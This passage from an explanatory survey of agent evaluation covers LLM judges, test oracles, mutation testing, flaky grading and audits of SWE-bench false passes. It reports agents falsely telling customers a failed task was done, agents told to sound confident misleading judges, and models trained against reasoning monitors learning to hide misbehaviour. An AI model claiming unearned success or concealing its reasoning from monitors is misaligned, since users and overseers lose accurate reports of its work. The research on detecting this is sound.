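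Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge makes the rewriting harmless, but it also removes useful information. Without the reasoning, o4-mini's recall fell by about 13 points, probably because the purpose of some actions was no longer clear. The other defences had a similar drawback. Khalifa and colleagues concluded that they mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at distinguishing real progress from invented progress.

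The study has some weaknesses. GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 traces, although it agreed completely with a human reviewer on a sample of 50. A separate model, instructed to mislead, wrote the misleading reasoning. But in a smaller experiment, the agents wrote the reasoning themselves. Two agents based on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points.

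### Agents that report success after failing

Agents also make false claims without being told to. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of these failures, or 36 percent, the agent told the customer in its last message that it had completed the request. Advani calls this *false success*.

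The share was 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the shop tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check what had happened. Only one set of tasks allowed this, so it may not be the reason for the difference. By model, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Advani identified false success by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". Human reviewers agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels in a sample. As a further check, Advani used AppWorld, where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database before they stop. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8 percent. This figure covers only two agent designs that sometimes report failure, and it leaves out runs that stopped without a record. Advani treats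 the execution-based verdict as correct in both benchmarks, so if the grader wrongly failed a run, the agent's accurate claim of success could be counted as false.

Advani measured how well judges catch these cases using AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Across five judge models and several sets of instructions, the best result on τ²-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was missing from the trace. Giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on this.

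The judges rated agents that admitted failure as much more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agents' calls to other programs, with no closing message, and their best score for telling false successes from admitted failures was 0.54. Advani attributes this score to the judges' tendency to treat long and complex sequences of calls as signs of success, even if none of the calls changed anything.

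A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in its training data. If staff reviewed the 10 percent of runs ranked most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13 percent using the best judge's. But the classifier was trained on runs that the database check had already graded. Its score also fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, so it would need new graded examples for each kind of work.

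### Why written reasoning can be misleading

In the check-in example, a careful reader of the trace could detect the false statement about the website. The stated reasoning can also be wrong about how the model reached its answer, which is harder to detect because the trace contains no independent record of the model's internal computation.

A language model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, one piece of text after another. The written steps can influence the answer, but they may leave out other things that influenced it. The model may be likely to give a particular answer from the start, then write a plausible argument for it. Training on outcomes alone does little to prevent this, because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever steps come before it. Uesato and colleagues found trace errors that fit this explanation, in solutions that reached the right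 answer despite a wrong step.

Rewarding good reasoning directly may only teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide misbehaviour from it. Advani found a less deliberate version of this in Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its false successes, the model explained in its reasoning why an action should have worked but didn't check whether it had. Monitors of AI agents typically read this reasoning along with the agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a blog post about its tests of models before release, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

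### The effect of the judge's instructions

Even with a fixed trace, a judge's verdict depends on how "success" is defined. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave each judge the same evidence under two rules, using runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on the same 300 tasks from AgentRewardBench. Judges had to decide whether the agent had probably succeeded under the first rule, and whether the record supported the conclusion that it had under the second.

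| Judge | Claude's lead, probable success | Claude's lead, supported success | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8.33 | 1.33 | 7.00 (3.67 to 10.50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.00 | 4.83 | 1.17 (−2.33 to 4.83) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.50 | 7.50 | 2.00 (−1.17 to 5.33) |

With Astra as the judge, the stricter rule removed most of Claude's lead. The effect was smaller with the other two judges and could be due to chance. When Astra could also answer "unresolved", it did so for 23.2 percent of Claude's runs and 12.7 percent of Qwen's. The stricter rule hurt Claude more because more of its runs left the outcome unclear.

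The choice of reference matters at least as much. Claude led by 10.67 points according to the human experts, but by only 0.67 points according to the benchmarks' own rewards. The WebArena results above suggest a reason, since the rules put Claude's success rate 24 points below the experts' figure but Qwen's only 4 points below. An automatic check can hide a real difference between agents if it rejects more of the better agent's correct work.

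### Which advantages of execution hold up?

The clearest advantage of running the output is that the agent cannot pass by arguing persuasively that it succeeded. A check that reads a date from a database gets the same value whatever the agent wrote about it. This protection covers only the parts of a grader that inspect the result. Where WebArena uses a language model to check an answer, the agent's wording can still sway the grade. The protection also depends on the agent being unable to change the grader. Khalifa and colleagues chose web tasks partly because the agents could not manipulate their environment, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit the files that its tests use.

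Running the output also avoids having to judge the agent's method. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step as negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, so a labeller had to decide whether an unusual step made sense. Testing the finished work does not require that decision, but a test can still reject a valid method if it checks a detail that the task left open.

Tests are also more repeatable. A test normally gives the same verdict each time if the software, the starting state and the agent's work are the same, while a judge may not. Wang and colleagues asked each judge twice about every run and averaged the answers, because the two could differ. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose the better of two English answers, then swapped their order and asked again. The model picked the same answer both times in only 63 percent of cases. That experiment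 used just ten reference answers and no agent traces, so it is weak evidence of how often stronger judges change their verdicts on agents.

Accuracy, however, depends on the quality of the tests. The rule that rejected the full sentence about Acadia National Park would reject it every time. Whether such an error matters more than a judge's false pass depends on what the grades are used for. Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is worse when a company is deciding whether to release an agent, since it can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to another attempt. By that standard, the rules in AgentRewardBench did better than the judges, despite missing so many successes. But when the goal is to measure how far one agent is ahead of another, false fails can do as much damage as false passes, as Claude's lead of 0.67 points shows.

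## How much can a finite set of tests prove?

Passing the tests shows only that the work handles the tested inputs, but anyone who uses it cares about all the other inputs too. One way to reason about those is to treat the tests as a random sample, as a pollster treats survey respondents.

### Tests as a random sample

Suppose that a program gives wrong results on a share p of all inputs, and that the grader draws n test inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the program passes all of them with probability

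(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs has about a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests on randomly chosen inputs. The grader would need 299 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of a program that has passed every test. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

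| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 (about the average for HumanEval) | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The confidence level means that a program with an error rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The probability that a particular program is good also depends on how common good programs are.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, used this calculation to test whether cutting off a grader's internet access would make it reject patches it had accepted before. The change affected 59 patches in the programming language Go, and the offline grader rejected none of them. The upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95 percent, so the result does not rule out a rate of 3 percent, the threshold the researchers had set. They would have needed 99 patches to rule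 it out. The 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task may well be rejected together. If tasks are counted instead of patches, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29 percent.

### When people choose the inputs

Test authors rarely draw inputs at random, and with good reason, since random inputs can miss faults that a well-chosen input would catch. If the task is to find the second-largest distinct number in a list, the incorrect program `sorted(xs)[-2]` fails only when the largest number occurs more than once. That happens in about one in 400,000 lists of five random whole numbers between 1 and a million, so the program would almost certainly pass 100 random tests. A person who thinks of repeated values can catch the fault with a single test, such as [5, 5, 4].

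The rule of three therefore doesn't apply to hand-picked tests. They can provide much stronger evidence than a random sample of the same size if their author foresaw the likely mistakes, or much weaker evidence if they all cover the same easy case. They may also overlap. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but if many of them run the same few functions, they provide less evidence than 51 independent checks.

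An error rate also counts every input equally, although a rare input can matter most. Django's faulty username check gave the right answer for almost every real user, because hardly anyone chooses a name that ends in a line break. But someone trying to get around the check would send such a name.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra discussed exceptions in the same text. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can in principle try them all. This is practical for a function that takes the number of a month, but a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take 585 years.

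Analysing the code instead of running it does not solve the problem in general. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, cites Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, but only with a precise statement of what it should do, which few agent tasks include.

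### Knowing the right answer

Every test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call the challenge of telling the two apart the "test oracle problem". They note that researchers had spent almost four decades on generating test inputs automatically without solving the problem of checking the results.

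An oracle D is a function that accepts or rejects an observed behaviour a. We can compare it with an imaginary oracle G, the *ground truth*, which is always right. D is *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and an unsound oracle causes false passes. D is *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour (G(a) ⇒ D(a)), and an incomplete oracle causes false fails. In general, an oracle can't be both sound and complete, and nobody knows G except in trivial cases.

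Barr and colleagues group the literature by where the oracle comes from:

- A *specified* oracle compares behaviour with a formal specification.
- A *derived* oracle comes from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are similar, since they require the repaired program to keep behaving as the old one did.
- An *implicit* oracle looks for faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as a crash.
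- If none of these is available, a person has to check the results.

A derived oracle can sometimes check a program without the right answer. *Metamorphic testing* runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as expected. Shuffling a list should not change its second-largest distinct number, and doubling every item should double the result. The incorrect program `sorted(xs)[-2]` satisfies both rules. It breaks a third rule, that duplicating an item should not change the result, because it returns 4 for [5, 4] and 5 for [5, 5, 4].

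A weak oracle also makes each test less useful. If the oracle detects a wrong result only with probability d, the chance that a faulty program with error rate p passes n tests rises from (1 − p)ⁿ to (1 − pd)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, 100 tests and an oracle that detects half of the wrong results, the program passes 61 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

### Code coverage and planted faults

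Since the sampling formula rarely applies, developers need other ways to judge their tests. The most common is *code coverage*, which *Mind the Gap* (2023) defines as the percentage of the code, usually counted in lines or branches, that the tests execute. Coverage can reveal code that no test has run, but it doesn't show whether the results of the rest were properly checked. The test [3, 1, 2] covers 100 percent of the one-line program `sorted(xs)[-2]` but misses the fault.

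*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests notice faults. It has four steps:

1. Start with a program that passes all the tests.
2. Make many copies and plant one small fault in each, for example by replacing "less than" with "at most" or by deleting a function call. These copies are *mutants*.
3. Run the tests on every mutant. A mutant that fails at least one test is *killed*, and one that passes them all *survives*.
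4. Divide the number of killed mutants by the total to get the *mutation score*. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and these should not count, because no test could kill them.

Removing `set` from `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` creates a mutant, which is a slightly altered version of the program. Both versions return 2 for [3, 1, 2], so a test with that input doesn't detect the change. A test with [5, 5, 4] does, because the original returns 4 and the mutant returns 5. Zhong and colleagues also used mutants, in the form of altered database queries, to select their test databases.

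Studies disagree on how well coverage predicts fault detection. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation when they compared test suites of equal size. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and mutation score for tests that language models wrote for Python classes, partly because nearly all the tests had close to 100 percent coverage.

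A replication study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), used real bugs and got a more favourable result. When the models wrote tests from correct code, most coverage measures correlated moderately with the number of bugs found, at least in comparisons between models, but the correlations were weak when the code already had a bug. The mutation score was a strong indicator of which models wrote better tests.

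Mutation testing can also show why tests miss a fault. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) examined tests that accepted a program believed to be correct and rejected one believed to be broken. SWE-bench applies a similar check when it runs its tests with and without the human fix. The paper's tests caught only five of ten planted faults. Three of the missed faults could be triggered only by inputs that no test contained, and the other two corrupted internal data that no test checked.

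*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in the reference solutions of agent benchmarks. For DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, it removed one block of changes at a time from the human patch. At least one of these incomplete patches got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. For τ²-bench, it skipped a required action or changed one of its details in 146 airline and banking tasks. The grader caught every such near miss and accepted the correct runs on 89 tasks. On another 33, it caught only about half of the near misses on average. The remaining 24 tasks require no database change, and on 23 of these the grader had nothing else to check, so an agent that did nothing passed.

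Some benchmark developers now use mutants to improve their hidden tests. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) created wrong solutions by removing a required feature, altering a required value or condition, or changing how the program runs. It then added tests to catch the mutants that the original tests had missed, and wrote more tests for tasks whose original tests ran less than half of the code.

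*GameEngineBench* (2026), which grades agents on 110 programming tasks in the Unreal game engine, reports a mutation score of 97 percent on 567 mutants. This is an upper bound, because the developers had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. Much of the score comes from tests that run a complete game session. Tests of single functions killed 23 percent of the mutants, and tests of several components working together killed 44 percent.

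Mutants may not resemble the mistakes that agents make, so the developers also looked at real submissions. Of 493 submissions that passed every smaller test, 209 failed a test of the full game. Agents do not yet seem able to write tests this strong. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where agents write tests for 165 applications using only a description of each, the best agent's tests killed just over half of the mutants.

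### How many passing attempts are wrong?

The share of accepted attempts that are wrong depends on both the tests' error rates and how often the agent is correct. Suppose 30 percent of an agent's attempts are correct, and the tests accept 10 percent of wrong attempts and reject 5 percent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct, and 285 of these pass. The other 700 are wrong, and 70 of these pass. The agent scores 35.5 percent, and about a fifth of its passing attempts (70 of 355) are wrong.

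In general, if a is the share of correct attempts, f the false-pass rate and g the false-fail rate, then

score = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f

share of passing attempts that are wrong = (1 − a)f / score

The table keeps the same tests and changes only the agent.

| Correct attempts | Score | Passing attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 49% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 20% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1% |

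The tests overstate the success rate of agents that are right less than two-thirds of the time and understate that of better ones. An improvement of 10 percentage points in correct work raises the score by only 8.5 points. Even with identical tests, a pass from a weak agent, or on a hard task, is much weaker evidence that the work is correct than a pass from a strong agent on an easy task. Real error rates vary by benchmark and agent; *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which 7.8 percent of accepted SWE-bench Verified patches were wrong.

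### What repeated attempts do

An agent with several attempts at a task has several chances of a false pass. If every attempt is wrong and each has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent. An agent that submits the same wrong patch 20 times will normally get the same verdict each time.

*Resampling* means generating new solutions until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that imperfect tests limit how accurate resampling can be. More attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is correct. Rejecting a correct solution does less harm than passing an incorrect one, because the agent can try again.

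Across a set of tasks, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong can even rise with more attempts. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, on which each attempt is correct 60 percent of the time, and 50 that the agent can't solve. The tests accept all correct attempts and 10 percent of wrong ones. The table shows the expected results if the agent stops once an attempt passes.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks passed | Solved correctly | Passed with a wrong solution |
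|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 30 | 7 |
| 20 | 94 | 47 | 47 |

The agent soon passes nearly all the easy tasks, so most of the later passes come from tasks it cannot solve.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern with models from 2024. They used HumanEval's original tests to select solutions and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to decide whether the selected solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more false passes, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The researchers then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if attempts were free. Newer models would give different numbers, but there would still be a limit to what retries could achieve unless the checker never accepted wrong work, as with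 a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Repeated attempts also determine how to read pass@k and pass^k. If each attempt at a task passes independently with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

pass^k = qᵏ

Evaluators do not know q, so they use the counting formulas given earlier. These give the probability that k attempts picked at random from the recorded ones include at least one pass, or that all k pass.

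False passes inflate pass@k, as in the 88 percent example, and random false fails reduce pass^k. If an agent is always right but the tests reject 5 percent of its attempts at random, its pass^10 is about 60 percent.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured pass@k and pass^k on SWE-bench Verified. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4 percent chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 would have been 88 percent and pass^5 only 0.5 percent. The real figures are much closer together because the agent passed some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

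### When the same patch gets different verdicts

Developers often call test-based grading *deterministic*, meaning that the same work always gets the same verdict. In GameEngineBench, grading all 1,210 submissions a second time reproduced every verdict. But a verdict also depends on the machine, the installed software, the network and leftover files, and any of these can change.

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an extreme case in Consul, a system for connecting networked services. When the researchers repeatedly ran its tests on unchanged code, 225 tests failed in one set of three runs, but only 120 failed in a set of ten runs during a calmer period. About 96 percent of the verdicts that a change had broken Consul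 were false, so the researchers left the project out.

Leftover files can have a similar effect. Python stores compiled copies of programs to save time, and it uses the source file's size and timestamp to decide whether a copy is current. In some runs examined for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an agent set its changes aside and then restored them, which left an outdated copy that appeared current. The grader tested the old code instead of the agent's repair. The new version of the benchmark deletes these copies before testing.

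*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a test run that times out on an overloaded machine is not evidence about the code. Rerunning it is legitimate if the records show that only the environment changed, not the agent's work or the tests, but repeating a reliable test in the hope of a better result is not.

On well-maintained benchmarks, such problems seem to be uncommon. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 old evaluations of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, six times each. In half of the runs, the grader had only a quarter of a processor instead of four. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent verdicts, both on the same task. Another 23, or 1.19 percent, consistently differed from the original record:

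- Seven differed because someone had since revised the list of required tests.
- Nine involved tests that needed a web address, which the researchers' sealed environment couldn't reach.
- Seven had no known cause, and the difference disappeared on a second machine.

None of this changed which agent ranked first, but that agent led by 13 tasks, so the study doesn't show that close rankings are reliable. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues twice gave identical inputs to the language model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

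### Noise from the machine and the agent

Computing resources also affect the agent while it works. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict maximum.

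Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks but had no clear effect on the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points, while success rose by almost 4. The extra memory allowed approaches that were impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large software libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit.

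The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the agents ran under matching, documented conditions. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting resource limits. Its version 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task and repairs 19 tasks that were flaky or poorly specified. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that infrastructure problems also limited OpenAI to running 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

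Even on identical machines, an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times under the same settings. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that runs large models introduces small numerical differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

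An overall score can hide much of this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, but half of the scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. Single-run scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. With that much noise, two equally good agents can easily differ by up to 4 points when each runs once, but chance differences will usually stay below 1.3 points when each runs ten times. But extra runs do not correct a faulty test, because the same error occurs every time.

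## How often do hidden tests accept wrong solutions?

Researchers find false passes by using a stricter method to re-examine work that a test suite has accepted. EvalPlus (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) did this for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. It made new inputs by altering old ones according to their type. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing or repeating a random item in a list. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus added 80 times more tests.

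Starting from the test [3, 1, 2], this method catches the incorrect program `sorted(xs)[-2]` only if it repeats the 3. It therefore helps to try many alterations.

Such alterations suit a single function that takes simple values. But a new test for a project like Django has to go into the right file, import the right parts of the program and set them up before it can check anything. Audits of SWE-bench therefore used other methods, and their estimates of how many passing patches are wrong range from 1 to 31 percent.

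### Four audits of SWE-bench

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that a GPT-4-based agent had written for the full benchmark and that passed all their tests. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human-written one. They judged 32 patches (12.75 percent) to be incorrect fixes. They also blamed weak tests for accepting 37 incomplete fixes and 9 patches that changed the wrong files or functions, for a total of 78 patches, or 31 percent. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, which is a separate problem from weak tests.

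People who check patches by reading them can also make mistakes. One patch that Aleithan and colleagues labelled incorrect lets a program go through an ordered set backwards. They rejected it because it reverses only the keys of the dictionary that holds the set, while the human patch reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, going backwards through a dictionary yields only its keys, so on this description the two patches do the same thing, and running both would have shown whether they differ.

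SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request added or changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all the existing test files in each project. They ignored unstable tests and tests of coding style. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed a test that the human patch passed.

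A patch can also be wrong in a way that none of the developers' tests would catch. To find such cases, the researchers built PatchDiff, which asks a language model for tests that either the agent's patch or the human patch passes, but not both. It produced such a test for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic evaluation turned off. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates, which the human patch still rejected.

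A patch can differ from the human patch and still be correct, so Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the disputed behaviour. From the 22, they estimated that 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31 percent.

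UTBoost used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. The model located the files, then the functions, then the lines where a test belonged, and wrote the test. Whenever an agent's patch and the human patch gave different results, two researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, values were missing from both the x and the y data, but in the new test they were missing only from x. One agent's code removed the missing values from each list separately, so it stopped with an error on the new test because the lists ended up with different lengths.

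The audit found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Some tasks are in both selections, so the total may count some patches twice. The audit found these patches by adding new tests and by fixing a fault in SWE-bench's grader. The grader reads test results from a text log, and it sometimes recorded a comment as the name of a test, such as "Regression for #9362" in one Django task. Fixing this fault exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, some of which the new tests also caught.

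These corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0 percent, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2 percent, but both had 53.6 percent after the corrections.

SWE-ABS, from a team with the same lead researcher, is the largest of the four audits. It covers 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Its strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. The second-place agent took the lead, though its score also fell, from 77.4 to 65.4 percent.

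| Audit | Passing patches | Method | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Reading each patch | 31%, including 12.75% "incorrect fixes" |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877, from three agents | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | The same 877 | Also PatchDiff and a manual review of 77 patches | 11% (estimate) |
| UTBoost's tests, run for SWE-ABS | 11,041, from 30 agents | Tests by GPT-4o | 1.0% |
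| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | Tests by GPT-5, aimed at plausible mistakes | 19.8% |

### Why the estimates differ

The samples differ in agents and tasks. Aleithan and colleagues studied one early agent on the full benchmark, which includes many poorly specified tasks that OpenAI later left out of Verified. Among the agent's 112 passing patches on Verified, they found that 22 percent had incorrect or incomplete fixes.

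The strength of the new tests matters more. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches, and SWE-ABS's tests rejected about 20 times as many. Both sets of tests ran on the same patches, so differences between agents cannot explain the gap. An audit that finds few wrong patches may have used weak tests itself.

The audits also define "wrong" differently. Running all the developers' tests catches only patches that break behaviour the developers thought to test. In their manual review, Wang, Pradel and Liu counted a patch as wrong only if they were certain. SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails a strengthened test as wrong, even if the task's requirements are open to dispute. None of the audits measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch, which is a stricter standard.

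### How SWE-ABS strengthens tests

One SWE-bench task concerns the code in Django that starts a command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. The new code should pass the database password through an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Environment variables can hold only text, so the human patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

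SWE-ABS looks for such gaps in two stages. The first stage tries to test all the code that the repair affects:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the human patch and the original tests, then writes more tests that cover unusual cases.
2. It checks whether its tests demand details that only the human patch contains, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes those tests more general. The human patch must still pass.
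3. A program finds the relevant code by *slicing*. It starts from the lines that the human patch changed and traces which other lines in the same function or class affect them or depend on them.
4. A coverage tool lists the relevant lines that no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

The second stage uses mutants, here complete patches with a deliberate mistake:

5. GPT-5 writes up to two patches per task that are wrong in a subtle way but pass the original tests.
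6. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the human patch.
7. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it and that the human patch passes. If a patch that is equivalent to the human one fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

In the Django task, the original test uses the password "secret" and already runs the line that sets PGPASSWORD, so checking coverage would miss the gap. A mutant that leaves out the conversion would expose the gap by passing that test. The strengthened tests use a number as the password, so patches without the conversion fail.

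Another task is to make the astronomy library Astropy read a file format in which "NO", in any capitalisation, marks a missing value. GPT-5 wrote a patch that accepts "NO" and "no" but wrongly rejects "No". This patch also passed the original tests, which used only "NO" and "no".

The second stage exposed wrong patches in many more tasks. GPT-5's initial tests caught at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised this to 198, and adding the tests based on mutants raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues also classified 100 of the agent patches that the strengthened tests had rejected, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

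### Do model-written tests reject correct work?

A model that writes tests with access to the human patch may write tests that require every detail of that patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this fault in 53. In one case, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The human patch fixed the crash and also limited the displayed text to 42 characters. The new tests enforced this limit, which wasn't in the issue, so they rejected other working fixes.

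The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating their main results. They also report results without strengthening the tests for these tasks. In those results, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent, a more cautious estimate than 19.8 percent.

Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but this figure is the share of tasks with an over-strict test. It doesn't measure how many correct patches those tests rejected. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench have shown that the original tests can be over-strict too. Separately, the researchers judged 100 mutants themselves and agreed with the language models' vote on 98. That supports step 6, but it doesn't test whether the agents' rejected patches were wrong.

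The Django password task shows how hard that can be to decide. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the task is to pass the password in a particular way, and the description does not mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer might convert a numeric password to text anyway, and a missing conversion can cause a crash. But someone could argue that a password is text by definition. Wang, Pradel and Liu had an "undecided" category for disputes like this, and it held two-thirds of the patches they examined. SWE-ABS has no such category, which may explain part of the gap between 11 and 20 percent.

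### Why stronger agents can have more false passes

All of these percentages are shares of the patches that passed, but we can also use the SWE-ABS results to estimate roughly what share of wrong patches pass. The table covers four models that attempted Verified with the same simple command-line agent. The last two columns are calculated from the scores, assuming that the strengthened tests are right and that the original tests rejected only wrong patches.

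| Model | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS tests | Passing patches that are wrong | Wrong patches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% | 35% |
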